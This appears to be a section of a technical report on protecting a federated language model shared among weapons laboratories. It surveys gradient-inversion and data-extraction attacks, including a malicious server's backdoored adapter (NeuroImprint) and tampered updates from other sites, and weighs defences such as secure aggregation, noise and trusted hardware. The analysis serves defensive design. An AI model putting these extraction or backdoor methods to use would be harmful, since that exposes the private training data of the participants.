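The theorem assumes the sites' privacy rather than proving it. The modelled client computes the plain gradient step, w − η∇L, and sends the result without adding noise. For a fixed starting model and a fixed share of the data, that step has only one possible outcome. If changing a record changes the outcome, the original output goes from certain to impossible, and no finite ε can bound the ratio of those probabilities. The assumption therefore fails for ordinary federated averaging in nearly every case of interest.

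The printed definition also differs from standard differential privacy, which compares the probability of the same output under two datasets. The printed formula compares the probabilities of reaching two models, one associated with each dataset, from a single starting point. None of the three moves changes the overall dataset, so it is unclear how two states reached from that starting point could hold datasets that differ by a record. The proof checker certifies only that the conclusion follows from the definitions, so human reviewers have to judge whether the definitions describe the system that someone plans to run.

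Another theorem links ε to an attacker's advantage, which is how cryptographers measure how much better than chance the attacker can tell two cases apart. Kammüller argues for it in prose and gives the advantage as 1 − e^(−ε). This is a safe upper limit but not exact. At ε = 1, it implies that an attacker choosing between two equally likely cases could be right about 82% of the time, while the odds bound allows at most 73%.

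The formalisation gives federated learning a precise vocabulary and a way to extend a guarantee from the sites to the global model. The training algorithm must still provide the guarantee for each site, and in the modelled protocol every site sends its gradient step to the server unmodified.

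## What the exchanged updates reveal

An unmodified gradient step can give away the record that produced it. In the simplest case, recovering the record takes one division.

### Why an update can contain its input

A linear layer, the commonest building block of neural networks, multiplies its input *x* by a table of weights and adds a list of numbers called biases. Each row of the table produces one output, a_i = W_i·x + b_i. Raising the bias b_i by a small amount raises a_i by the same amount. Raising the weight on the third entry of *x* raises a_i by x₃ times as much. The gradients of the model's error L are therefore

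∂L/∂b_i = δ_i and ∂L/∂W_i = δ_i·x,

where δ_i is the rate at which the error rises with a_i. The weight gradient is a scaled copy of the input, and the bias gradient is the scale.

Suppose the input is (3, 1, 4) and the bias gradient is 0.2. The weight gradient is then (0.6, 0.2, 0.8), and dividing it by 0.2 gives back (3, 1, 4) exactly. Sending changed weights instead of gradients reveals the same input after one plain gradient descent step. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weights move by (−0.006, −0.002, −0.008) and the bias by −0.002, and the ratio is still (3, 1, 4). The learning rate cancels out, so the observer does not need to know it.

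*Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) proves that this works for a single example wherever the linear layer sits in the network, as long as at least one δ_i is not zero. A layer deep in the network receives a processed version of the record, so the division recovers that version. If only linear layers come before it, the observer can work back to the original record.

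Language models turn each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, by looking it up in a table. Anyone with the model has that table, so they can identify a token by recovering its embedding. The table's gradients can also reveal which tokens the training text contained. In models with separate input and output tables, only those tokens receive a gradient in the input table. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, used this to identify 866 of the 921 distinct tokens in a batch, with no false entries. For GPT-2, which uses one table for both input and output, they found 875 of 906, but about four in five of the tokens on their list were wrong. Even an unordered word list could do damage if it included the name of a secret programme.

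### How batches, local steps and averaging blend the inputs

Sites usually train on batches of examples, and a batch's gradient is the sum of its examples' gradients. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) shows that dividing the batch's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives a blend of the inputs, in proportions that sum to one. Suppose a second input, (1, 5, 2), contributes a bias gradient of 0.3. The combined weight gradient is (0.9, 1.7, 1.4), the combined bias gradient is 0.5, and division gives (1.8, 3.4, 2.8). This blend of 40% of the first input and 60% of the second matches neither input.

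Another row of the same layer will mix the two inputs in different proportions and might give (2.5, 2, 3.5). Both inputs must lie on the straight line through these two blends, but the line alone does not show where. With text, the observer can go through the vocabulary and check which tokens' embeddings lie on the line. More inputs turn the line into a larger flat space, and the same check works until that space fills every dimension the layer has. This happens at around *d* tokens, where *d* is the number of values in each input to the layer (the model's width). Every token in the vocabulary then passes the check, so the observer can no longer use it to narrow down the inputs.

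Several local steps blend the inputs further. Under plain gradient descent, each step changes a row's weights by −ηδ_i·x and its bias by −ηδ_i, so dividing the total weight change by the total bias change gives a blend of everything the layer received, regardless of the number of steps. Deeper layers receive slightly different inputs at each step because the layers before them are changing, so the observer has more inputs to separate.

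The choice of optimiser matters more than the number of steps. Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale each weight's step according to that weight's recent gradients. On the first step, Adam moves every weight and bias by about the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. For the input (3, 1, 4), all three weights and the bias move by the same amount, so dividing each weight's change by the bias's change gives (1, 1, 1), which preserves only the signs of the input.

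Averaging across sites blends the inputs of many batches, as a larger batch would. None of these operations adds randomness calibrated to hide a record. They make the inputs harder for an observer to recover, and the difficulty depends on the amount of text, the model and what the observer already knows.

An update's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to recover the training text. An update to the 70-billion-weight version of Chandler is roughly two hundred times as large as Sandia's first set of text, so its size sets no useful limit on how much of that text it could reveal, but this does not prove that the text is recoverable. Geiping and colleagues point out that even when the gradient has more numbers than the input, the difficulty depends on how irregularly the gradient responds to changes in the input.

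### From small images to whole sentences

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, showed that training data can be recovered from gradients, which engineers had for years assumed were safe to share. Their method, which does not rely on division, starts with random data, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the data until its gradient matches the observed one. It recovered small images almost pixel for pixel and, using gradients from the language model BERT, most of the wording of three sentences from a conference website. The method worked for batches of up to eight and images of up to 64 × 64 pixels, on networks with random weights.

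Of the defences they tried, Zhu and colleagues favoured compressing the gradient by setting its smallest entries to zero. Their attack failed when more than about 20% of the entries were zeroed, and earlier work had compressed gradients more than 300-fold without losing accuracy. At 300-fold compression, an update to a 70-billion-weight model would be slightly smaller than Sandia's text. It would still be large enough to hold more than 100,000 reports of 4,000 characters each.

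Geiping and colleagues removed several of the early limits by matching the gradient's direction and ignoring its length. They reconstructed recognisable photographs from deep, trained networks, and recovered several images even from a gradient averaged over 100. The results varied greatly between pictures: two photographs of fish came out clearly, but almost nothing could be recovered of a black swan. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular record is safe.

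Text was harder to recover than pictures because a small error may make a word useless but only blurs a picture. Shrikanth and colleagues describe DAGER, a 2024 method that checks the vocabulary roughly as explained above. It recovered up to 128 sentences at a time almost exactly, but failed once the number of tokens approached the model's width. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) introduced an attack that works despite dropout, the random switching-off of parts of a model during training. *SOMP* (2026) recovers several texts from one combined gradient by searching for a small set of candidates that together account for it. In all these attacks, the attacker must be the server or someone who has intercepted its traffic, but does not need to interfere with training.

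### When another site is the attacker

Any participant can carry out the November 2026 attack by Shrikanth and colleagues without the server's help. The participant compares two successive global models to obtain the average update, then subtracts its own contribution to get the average of everyone else's gradients. It searches for sentences whose gradients fit that average, subtracts the gradients of those it finds, and repeats the search on the remainder. In one test, the average covered 128 short film-review sentences from four clients. The first pass found 51, and seven more passes brought the total to 100.

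In tests, the attack recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly from averaged updates containing up to four times as many tokens as the model's width. DAGER and SOMP, which were designed for servers, recovered no complete sentences under the same conditions. Hiding each site's update from the server would not stop this attack, because it starts from the average that every site receives.

The attack works fully only on models that run two of their main components in parallel, such as Pythia and GPT-J. Meta's Llama models, which Chandler started from, run those components one after the other, and a reduced version of the attack for that design makes more errors. Recovery was complete for text of up to 48 tokens but dropped sharply at 96. At 96 tokens, a third of the sentences the method accepted were wrong, despite the 100% precision reported in the paper's summary. Recovery also approached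 zero as each average covered more data.

Chandler's scale is far outside the range where the attack works. GPT-J, the largest model in the study, has a width of 4,096. If a site put 150 million tokens through a model that wide between two exchanges, the ratio of tokens to width would be about 37,000, while the ratio for the 80.2% result was at most four. A site that exchanged updates after every small batch would be much more exposed.

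Shrikanth and colleagues also report unchanged recovery across 20 combinations of learning rate and number of local steps. But in the attack they describe, each client computes a single gradient from the shared weights, so the claim about local steps needs confirmation in a system where clients take multiple steps before sending an update.

Rashid, Dasu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering*, study that kind of system, in which sites share only weights after many local steps. Their attack exploits the global model's memorization of a site's unusual text, which is strongest just after that site takes part and then gradually fades, so it doesn't need to work out the gradients. The attacker is another site that saves the global model from each round. It identifies the rounds in which a site with the kind of data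 the attacker wants probably took part, then exaggerates the weight changes that go with unusual text. Finally, it gives the altered model the opening words of a document and lets the model complete the rest.

The attack recovered up to 63% of the test secrets, such as phone numbers and passwords, without interfering with training. The figure rose to 71% when the attacker also sent tampered updates during training. A secret counted as recovered if it was among the model's three best guesses. The team tested Gemma, Llama-2, GPT-2 and BERT.

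The attacker must know the words around the secret, and the secret must look unlike ordinary prose. Rashid and colleagues consider the first condition realistic because so much business text follows templates. Test reports and military messages also follow templates. A plainly worded sentence about a human source would be less exposed to this method.

Their result also affects how a federation should test for leaks. Models from intermediate rounds can reveal more than the final one, so testing only the final model would miss some of what another site could learn.

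### When the server alters the model

Security researchers call a party honest-but-curious if it follows the protocol but studies everything it receives. A malicious party may also change what it sends. This difference matters most for the server, because each site trains whatever model the server provides. An intruder who takes over an honest server has the same power as a malicious server.

*From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a malicious server can recover training texts. The attack, NeuroImprint, targets sites that train only adapters, which are small modules attached to a model whose other weights stay fixed. The server supplies an adapter that directs each text to its own row of a linear layer and lets that row change only once. This prevents texts from blending and successive Adam steps from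 accumulating in the same row, so the server can recover each text by division. The adapter does not harm the model's performance because it adds the same amount to every number entering the next operation, which subtracts the average and so cancels the addition.

The test federation had ten clients with 800 texts each and used secure aggregation. Every client trained for 16 steps on batches of 50, and the adapter had 2,000 rows for storing texts. The attack recovered 59% to 79% of the target client's texts, according to the paper's summary, although one detailed result is as low as 53%. The models ranged from BERT to a 3-billion-parameter Llama, and the texts were up to 512 tokens long.

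The recovered text was nearly exact with plain gradient descent but less accurate with AdamW, where its average similarity in meaning to the originals ranged from 0.52 to 0.93 (1 is a perfect match). In one AdamW example, a passage about the singer Beyoncé came back with garbled grammar and a misspelt name, but the date, the length of her career break and her visit to the Great Wall of China were still there. In an intelligence report, details like these may be the information that needs to stay secret.

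Adam's first step preserves little more than signs, but much of the text still survives, probably because each token has many signs. The adapter for BERT keeps 64 numbers per token, and 64 signs can form far more patterns than any vocabulary has entries. Tokens with similar meanings may still share most of their signs, which would explain the wrong prepositions in the Beyoncé text.

To get around secure aggregation, the server sends the working adapter to its target and an inactive version to everyone else. In the layer that stores the texts, the sum then comes almost entirely from the target. Sites could detect this by comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the models they received. If the server sent everyone the same working adapter, it could still recover texts but could not tell which site each came from. It would also need more rows. The attack works well with more than two rows per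 text, so 8,000 texts would need over 16,000 rows, which would take about 1.6 GB for the Llama model, compared with 200 MB for 2,000 rows.

To set up the adapter, the server also needs sample text that resembles the target's data. When Shi and colleagues used general questions and answers to prepare an attack on medical ones, the recovery rate fell to about 25% in the worst case. An outside company would have trouble finding text that resembles weapons research, but a partner laboratory would not.

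The attacks therefore need quite different amounts of power:

| Attack | Attacker | Interference with training | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Server or neighbouring site | None | One participant's gradient from a small batch |
| Geiping and colleagues | Server | None | One participant's update, images only |
| *SOMP* | Server | None | A gradient that combines several texts |
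| Shrikanth and colleagues | Another site | None | Little text per round, suitable model design |
| Rashid and colleagues, up to 63% | Another site | None | Models from many rounds, known surrounding text |
| Rashid and colleagues, up to 71% | Another site | Tampered updates | The same |
| Shi and colleagues | Server | Altered adapter | Similar sample text, unchecked adapter |

### Traces and defences

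A server leaves evidence when it alters the model, but not when it only studies updates. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their adapter contains repeated rows and unusual biases, which a site could look for before training, and that disguising them would make the attack less effective. The adapter also relies on a non-standard activation function, the rule that decides which outputs a layer passes on. A site that runs its own approved copy of the model code, and accepts only numbers from the server, would never run that function. This may be the defence that takes the least extra work for a classified federation, which would need to approve its software anyway.

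In *TriShield*, Wei (2026) proposes a three-part defence against NeuroImprint. The site first resets any suspicious rows. It then fills Adam's memory with gradients from public text, so that the first update is never a private one. Before sending its update, it keeps only the directions that seem useful for the task, based on public examples. Wei claims that this makes reconstruction impossible with no loss of usefulness.

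The proof assumes that the server's hidden storage lies entirely outside those useful directions, so a filter that keeps only those directions removes the storage by definition. A different attack might not satisfy that assumption. When Wei let the filter keep more directions, one variant of the attack recovered half of its targets. The accuracy tests used 15 private texts, and the large-scale figures are projections. Wei also places the storage inside LoRA adapters, a compact type that Shi and colleagues consider unsuitable for storing texts, so the experiments do not test Shi and colleagues' attack as designed. The check for suspicious rows is still worth having, but the claim of impossibility goes well beyond the evidence.

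Adding noise to updates has worked better, but it can make the model less accurate. Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.01 stopped the attack by Zhu and colleagues but cut the model's accuracy from 76.3% to 45.3%. At a variance of 0.001, accuracy was 73.3% and the images still leaked. Shrikanth and colleagues found that every level of noise they tried reduced exact recovery from 100 sentences to none. Clipping the gradients, which limits their length, had no effect.

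Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, compared two training methods that are both called differentially private. The standard method, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise, greatly reduced reconstruction, with a moderate loss of accuracy. The other, which replaces the explicit noise with an extra term in the training objective, kept the accuracy but did not prevent reconstruction. A designer therefore needs to know which algorithm a "differentially private" system runs. Even if added noise defeats one attack, epsilon still has to be calculated separately.

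### Why a failed attack is not a proof

Several researchers think the danger is overstated. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, found that some attacks relied on strong assumptions and became much weaker without them. Combining defences helped even when those assumptions held. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) concluded that earlier work had "likely exaggerated the risks", because large batches and many local steps usually prevent an attacker from recovering any training images. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, also judged the threat to practical systems limited.

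These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could recover Sandia's archive from a single Chandler update. No published attack has recovered anywhere near that much data with an honest server. Most attacks also assume that the attacker has intercepted a single site's gradient and knows all the model's weights, as *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) explains. Encryption in transit keeps outsiders from reading the gradient, but every participant has the weights.

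But the sceptics' findings cover only the attacks that existed when they wrote. Huang and colleagues said only that the leading attacks could "currently" be defended against. Averaging over several clients effectively prevented exact text recovery until Shrikanth and colleagues achieved it on small models. AdamW and many local steps were also barriers, but a malicious server can now avoid both. Secrets may need protection for decades, and anyone who stored an update in 2026 can try attacks developed by 2030 on it.

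Many adversaries also have an easier task than reconstructing a document from nothing. Suppose someone knows a whole report except for one measurement, which they have narrowed down to ten values. If they also know the site's other training data and settings, they can compute the update each version would produce and see which one matches. Without added noise, different versions almost always give different updates, which is why no finite epsilon holds for a plain gradient step. Rounding on real hardware may blur the comparison, but nobody has calibrated it to protect data. Few outsiders know that much about a site's archive, but another laboratory with copies of most of the same reports might.

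## Hiding each site's update from the aggregator

An adversary can test guesses about a report against an update only if it has the update. In ordinary federated averaging, the aggregator receives an update from every site in every round, although it needs only their sum. Secure aggregation gives it the sum without the individual updates. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues designed the standard protocol at Google for phones that may lose their connection at any moment, and described it in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017).

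### Masks that cancel

Each pair of sites agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One site adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. For example, suppose sites A, B and C have updates 5, 7 and 9, and do all arithmetic modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. A and B share the mask 30, A and C share 12, and B and C share 55.

| Site | Update | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
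| A | 5 | + 30 + 12 | 47 |
| B | 7 | − 30 + 55 | 32 |
| C | 9 | − 12 − 55 | 42 (that is, −58 + 100) |

The aggregator adds 47, 32 and 42 and gets 121, or 21 modulo 100, which is 5 + 7 + 9. The masks cancel because each was added once and subtracted once. If the masks are truly random, any three updates that sum to 21 would be equally likely to produce these messages, so the messages reveal only the sum.

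A real update has billions of entries, each rounded to a whole number, and the modulus must be large enough that the sum never wraps around. Exchanging masks that long would take a lot of bandwidth, so each pair of sites runs a Diffie-Hellman key exchange instead. Each site publishes a number and combines the other's number with its own secret, which gives both sites the same key. A pseudorandom generator then stretches the key into a mask as long as the update. For a weighted average, each site multiplies its update by its example count and appends the count as one more entry. The aggregator divides the total of the weighted updates by the total count, without learning any single site's count.

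### When a site drops out

Suppose C's connection fails after the sites have agreed on masks. The messages from A and B sum to 79, but their updates sum to 12. The difference of 67 comes from the masks A and B each share with C, which remain because C's message didn't arrive to cancel them.

To prepare for this, every site initially uses Shamir's secret sharing to split its secret key into shares, and gives one to each of the other sites. Any *t* shares recover the secret, and fewer reveal nothing about it. For *t* = 2, the shares are points on a straight line. To share the secret 17 modulo 101, a site picks a random slope, say 40, and hands out the line's heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 57, 97 and 36. Any two points determine the line, and its height at position 0 is the secret. A single point fits every possible secret equally well. When C disappears, A and B send the aggregator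 their shares of C's key, and the aggregator uses them to recompute the masks 12 and 55 and remove them.

This repair can expose a site's update. If C was just slow and its 42 arrives late, the aggregator can add back 12 and 55 to get C's update, 9. A dishonest aggregator could do the same to any site by claiming that the site had dropped out. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each site add another mask, generated from a private seed that the site also splits into shares. If C's private mask is 20, it sends 62 instead of 42, and removing the pairwise masks leaves 29. For each site, the others reveal shares of its key if it dropped out or of its private seed if it didn't, but never both.

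### What the theorem requires

The proof uses the simulation-based definition of security. Suppose *c* sites pool everything they see with the aggregator. If all parties follow the protocol and *c* is smaller than *t*, the coalition learns nothing beyond its own inputs and the sum of the other surviving sites' updates.

If the aggregator may cheat, the protocol needs a stricter condition, 2t > n + c. To expose a site, the aggregator needs t shares of the site's key and t shares of its private seed, or 2t in all. Each of the n − c honest sites hands over at most one share, and each of the c colluders can hand over two, so the aggregator can collect at most n + c. When the condition holds, the sum that the aggregator learns always includes at least t − c honest sites.

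| Sites | Threshold *t* | Dropouts tolerated | Colluding sites tolerated | Honest sites in the sum, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

A three-site federation can tolerate one dropout or one colluding site, but not both. The inequality would allow two colluding sites at *t* = 3, but the sum of the honest sites' updates would then be a single site's update. The paper's simpler rule, that fewer than a third of the sites may collude, allows no colluding sites in a federation of three.

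If the aggregator may cheat, the proof also requires authenticated keys. Without them, the aggregator could pose to A as both B and C, collect all of A's shares, and unmask A's update. The surviving sites must also sign the list of who is left before anyone reveals a share, or the aggregator could give different sites different lists. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) adds commitments and signed receipts to guard against a cheating aggregator, but still assumes that the initial key registration was honest. Three laboratories can meet that condition more easily than a million phones can, because their staff can compare public keys in person.

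The theorem protects the secrecy of the inputs, but a malicious site can still spoil the result by sending nonsense. Secure aggregation makes this harder to catch. *Encryptability As a Coordinate Choice* (2026) observes of a homomorphic version that a server that cannot read updates cannot spot poisoned ones, so the method suits federations that have vetted their members. Hiding updates from the aggregator therefore removes one chance to notice tampering like that in Rashid and colleagues' stronger attack. The theorem also does not cover the model that the aggregator sends out, which NeuroImprint used to get around secure aggregation.

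Masking adds little overhead, even for a large language model. By the paper's formula, three sites training a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights must send 18 bits per entry so that the sum fits, which raises traffic by an eighth, to about 158 GB per site. Nearly all the computing goes into generating masks. The 2017 prototype generated about 72 million mask entries a second on a single thread. At that rate, the three masks each site needs would take about 50 minutes, and the work is easy to split among processors. The overhead per site grows with the number of sites, which becomes a problem for very large federations. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* describes a method that largely removes this growth, though few classified federations will ever need it.

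### Secrets that must last for decades

Truly random masks would give perfect secrecy against any amount of computing power. Masks that come from a short key are secure only while nobody can solve the mathematical problem behind the key exchange, and a large quantum computer could solve the one behind Diffie-Hellman. An aggregator that kept its records from 2026 could then recompute every pairwise mask, decrypt the shares of every private seed, and read each site's update from each round.

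The usual remedy is to replace Diffie-Hellman with a scheme built on lattices, grids of points in many dimensions in which certain search problems seem hard even for quantum computers. The American standards agency NIST has standardised two such schemes, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026) describes an earlier adaptation of secure aggregation that worked for moderate-sized networks but ran much more slowly because lattice keys are larger. The larger keys matter for phones but hardly at all here, since a key of about a kilobyte is negligible beside a 158 GB update. *TAPAS* (2026) bases two-server aggregation on lattice assumptions alone. It also reports that LZKSA, a recent lattice-based proof system for secure aggregation, leaks secrets and can accept false statements, which shows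 that a new protocol can fail through faulty design even if the underlying lattice problem remains hard.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic released four papers on the lattice problems, with results found by an internal version of its Claude model. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one paper gives new methods by which a quantum computer could attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, while the other three support the security of lattice schemes. The attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. In Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026), an MIT cryptographer said it would take quantum computers "larger than the Earth", and Anthropic said it had tried and failed to turn the method into a practical threat.

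ML-KEM is still trusted because neither people nor, more recently, machines have found a good attack on it, but machines are searching at an increasing rate. For material that has to stay secret until 2060, a designer can avoid relying on a single mathematical problem by having each pair of sites apply two masks, one from a lattice key and one from an unrelated scheme. The masks add together, so an attacker must remove both. The secret shares then need double encryption too. *Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation via Code-Based Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) uses one alternative to lattices, the difficulty of decoding error-correcting codes.

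A small federation can also do without hard problems altogether. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Capacity of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, require that the messages carry exactly zero information about honest sites' updates beyond their sum, whatever computer the adversary owns. They prove that *N* sites, up to *T* of which collude with the server, need at least

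N(N − 1)/(N − T)

random symbols for every symbol of the update, and they give a scheme that needs no more. For three sites and one colluder this comes to three, or one full-length mask for each pair, as in the worked example. With 70 billion weights, each pair would use 158 GB of random numbers per round and about 1.3 TB over eight rounds. A courier could carry that on one drive.

The result assumes that everyone follows the protocol, every site completes the round, and the sites have private channels for exchanging the random numbers. If those channels rely on public-key encryption, the updates stay secret only as long as the encryption remains unbroken. This is why a courier carries the random numbers instead. The sites must also never use a mask twice, and they must destroy each one after its round.

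### Why few sites is the hard case

The aggregator learns the sum of the updates, and each site can also work it out from successive global models. With only two sites, each can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's, however secure the protocol is.

With three sites, any two can expose the third. If A and B subtract their updates, 5 and 7, from the total of 21, they get C's update, 9. Bonawitz and colleagues prove that a coalition of sites without the server learns nothing about the others at any threshold, but in their theorem the sites never receive the result. A federation that returns the model to its members therefore loses that guarantee. Even alone, A can subtract its own 5 and learn that the other two updates sum to 16. The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues starts from such a partial sum.

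An intruder in two networks, or an administrator with accounts on both, can have the same effect as deliberate collusion. The aggregator also usually runs at one of the sites. Chandler's server is apparently at Sandia, so a cautious designer adding secure aggregation to such a system would assume from the start that the server and Sandia collude. With a threshold of two, losing Los Alamos for one round would then reveal Livermore's update to Sandia. A threshold of three would stop the round instead, protecting the update but possibly wasting booked supercomputer time.

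The relevant count is therefore the number of independent parties. Registering ten departments of one laboratory as ten sites improves the figures in the table but does not protect that laboratory from anyone outside it.

An aggregator can also recover a site's update by comparing rounds in which different sites were absent. Suppose the updates stay the same and a different site is missing each time, so that the aggregator sees A + B = 12, B + C = 16 and A + C = 14. Adding the first and last sums, subtracting the middle one and halving the result gives A's update, 5, even though each round was secure on its own. Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021) carried out this kind of attack in *Gradient Disaggregation* for federations of up to thousands of users. Their server had no record of who took part in which round. It used only the sums and routine statistics on how often each device had trained to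 reconstruct that record, and then the individual updates.

The attack assumes that the server can hold the model fixed so that each user's update repeats, though a variant handles updates that change between rounds by treating the changes as noise. In a federation of three sites, the aggregator already knows which sites took part in each round. Running a round only when every site takes part removes the differences in participation that the attack exploits.

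### How much the sum reveals

Adding more honest sites buries each update deeper. Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, measure how deep with mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. For one round with *N* sites and batches of *B* examples, they prove that the sum reveals at most

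C·d*/((N − 1)·B) + (d*/2)·log(N/(N − 1))

about any single site's update. Here C is a constant, and d* counts the independent directions in which gradients vary, which can be far fewer than the model's weights. The right-hand term is the classic formula for a signal in noise, with one site as the signal and the other N − 1 as the noise. For large *N* both terms shrink roughly in proportion to 1/N. Over many rounds the bound adds up, so a hundred rounds allow a hundred times the leakage.

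This bound offers little protection when there are few sites. If d* is one million, the noise term alone allows about 292,000 bits per round with three sites, the size of nine reports of 4,000 characters. With 20 sites it allows about 37,000 bits, roughly one report. These are upper limits, and the true leakage may be much lower.

In experiments with small image models, the leakage fell as the bound predicts. With more than 20 users, it was below 5% of the information in a batch when each user computed one gradient per round, and below 0.1% of the information in a user's dataset when each user made a full pass over their data. More local passes raised the leakage, although many local steps make reconstruction harder for the known attacks. An update can evidently contain more information about a site even when nobody yet knows how to extract it.

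The proof assumes that each site sends a single gradient, that the server and the sites follow the protocol, and that gradients behave roughly like bell-curve noise once rescaled, which rules out many common network designs. Colluding sites do not count towards *N*. The proof also assumes that every site's data comes from the same distribution. Compartments are bound to break this assumption because they exist to keep different kinds of information apart.

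Elkordy and colleagues give a counterexample in which three users' updates are zero in the last quarter of the entries and a fourth user's are not, so the sum reveals that part of the fourth user's update. They consider this very unlikely in practice, and they are surely right for images distributed at random among 50 users. But when a language model is trained across compartments, its input embedding table may receive gradients only for tokens in the training text. If a token occurs only in the China reports, the other sites add nothing to its row, and the aggregator sees that row of the China site's update.

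A small average leak can still expose some records completely. If 0.1% of the information in an archive of 100,000 equal-length reports leaks, that could be a faint trace of every report or the full contents of 100. Differential privacy limits the worst case, but it requires noise. In *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition*, Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr (2024) examined whether the other sites' updates could serve as that noise. They found that this works only if everything one site's update might contain also lies within the range of what the others' updates might add up to. They conclude that this condition almost never holds for models with more weights than data, so a federation that wants the guarantee still has to add noise.

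In *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data*, Faes, van den Berg and Amir Haeri (2026) tested how well an attacker could tell who had been in a dataset, with and without seeing each site's own summary. They extracted patterns of gene activity from the cells of 261 blood donors, some with lupus, whose records they divided among simulated sites. They scored the attack by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen participant above a randomly chosen outsider, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.906 when the attacker saw each site's summary and 0.609 when the attacker saw only the merged result, which is all that secure aggregation would reveal.

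That is a large drop, but it comes with caveats. The team describe 0.609 as the leakage under one standard attack, and a better attack might extract more. They also modelled secure aggregation rather than running it. Their method stacks the sites' summaries, but secure aggregation can only add. A version that adds would have to sum a far larger table, and the coordinator would see all of it. Site size also matters. With 20 donors at each site, the attack on individual summaries reached 0.98, but with 130 it reached only 0.61, about the same as for the merged result. By that measure, secure aggregation helps most when there are many small sites. A few large archives may gain much less, because each already averages over many records before sending anything.

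### Other ways to hide the updates

Pairwise masking is one of several ways to compute a sum in secret. Another is **homomorphic encryption**, which lets a server add numbers while they stay encrypted. The sites encrypt their updates, the aggregator adds the ciphertexts, and whoever holds the private key decrypts the total, so the aggregator need not learn even the sum. The protection depends on who has that key. If every site has a copy, one site that colludes with the aggregator can read all the updates. Threshold versions split the key so that several sites must cooperate to decrypt.

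Encrypting a 70-billion-weight update takes a lot of computation but is possible. Paillier's scheme, a standard choice for sums, turns 2,048 bits of data into 4,096 bits of ciphertext. At 18 bits per weight, one update would fill about 620 million ciphertexts, or 317 GB. If each took 10 milliseconds to produce, encryption would take 72 days on one processor core, or under two hours on a thousand cores. A quantum computer could break Paillier's scheme, though lattice-based alternatives exist. Training the model under encryption would be much slower than training it normally. A thousandfold slowdown, which is modest for such methods, would stretch Sandia's 15-hour run on the 8-billion-weight Chandler model to about 20 months.

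**Multiparty computation** divides the aggregator's job among several servers. A site splits its value of 5 into random shares such as 61, 80 and 64, which sum to 205, or 5 modulo 100. No single share reveals anything about the 5. In the three-server design of *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025), each server holds two of the three shares. This overlap lets the servers compare fingerprints of their results and abort if one of them has tampered. The servers can also jointly generate the noise for differential privacy, so that none of them knows it. But any two servers together hold all three shares and can read every update, so the design needs three operators who will not collude. If three laboratories form a federation and each hosts one server, any two can again collude to read the third's update. Replacing the random shares with short seeds reduces traffic to about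 twice the update's size.

**Trusted hardware** sets aside an area of encrypted memory that the machine's own operating system cannot read, and signs a statement, called an attestation, of which software is running inside. The aggregator can then work on plain updates, screen them for tampering, and add noise without its operator seeing them. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) reports at most 9% extra training time on models up to GPT-2, which is far smaller than Chandler's largest model. NVIDIA's H100 chips extend the protection to graphics processors.

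| Method | What the aggregator sees | Who must be trustworthy | Cost for a 70-billion-weight update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise masking | The sum | Enough sites, and whoever vouches for the keys | An eighth more traffic |
| Homomorphic encryption (Paillier) | Ciphertext | Holders of the decryption key | About 317 GB and 72 core-days per site |
| Multiparty computation, three servers | Random shares | At least two of the three servers | About twice the traffic |
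| Trusted hardware | Nothing, if the chip holds | Chip maker, firmware authors, anyone with access to the machine | Probably small, but measured only on much smaller models |

The hardware's guarantee is an engineering claim, and researchers keep refuting it. In 2025 the TEE.fail attack used a device between the processor and its DDR5 memory to monitor the traffic and extract attestation keys. Such devices were bulky and slowed the memory down, which made them easier to notice. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small board that runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. It discards selected writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. The encryption doesn't detect this, because the old data still decrypts correctly. The team used the board on Intel's TDX to put a protected machine into debug mode and forge its attestations.

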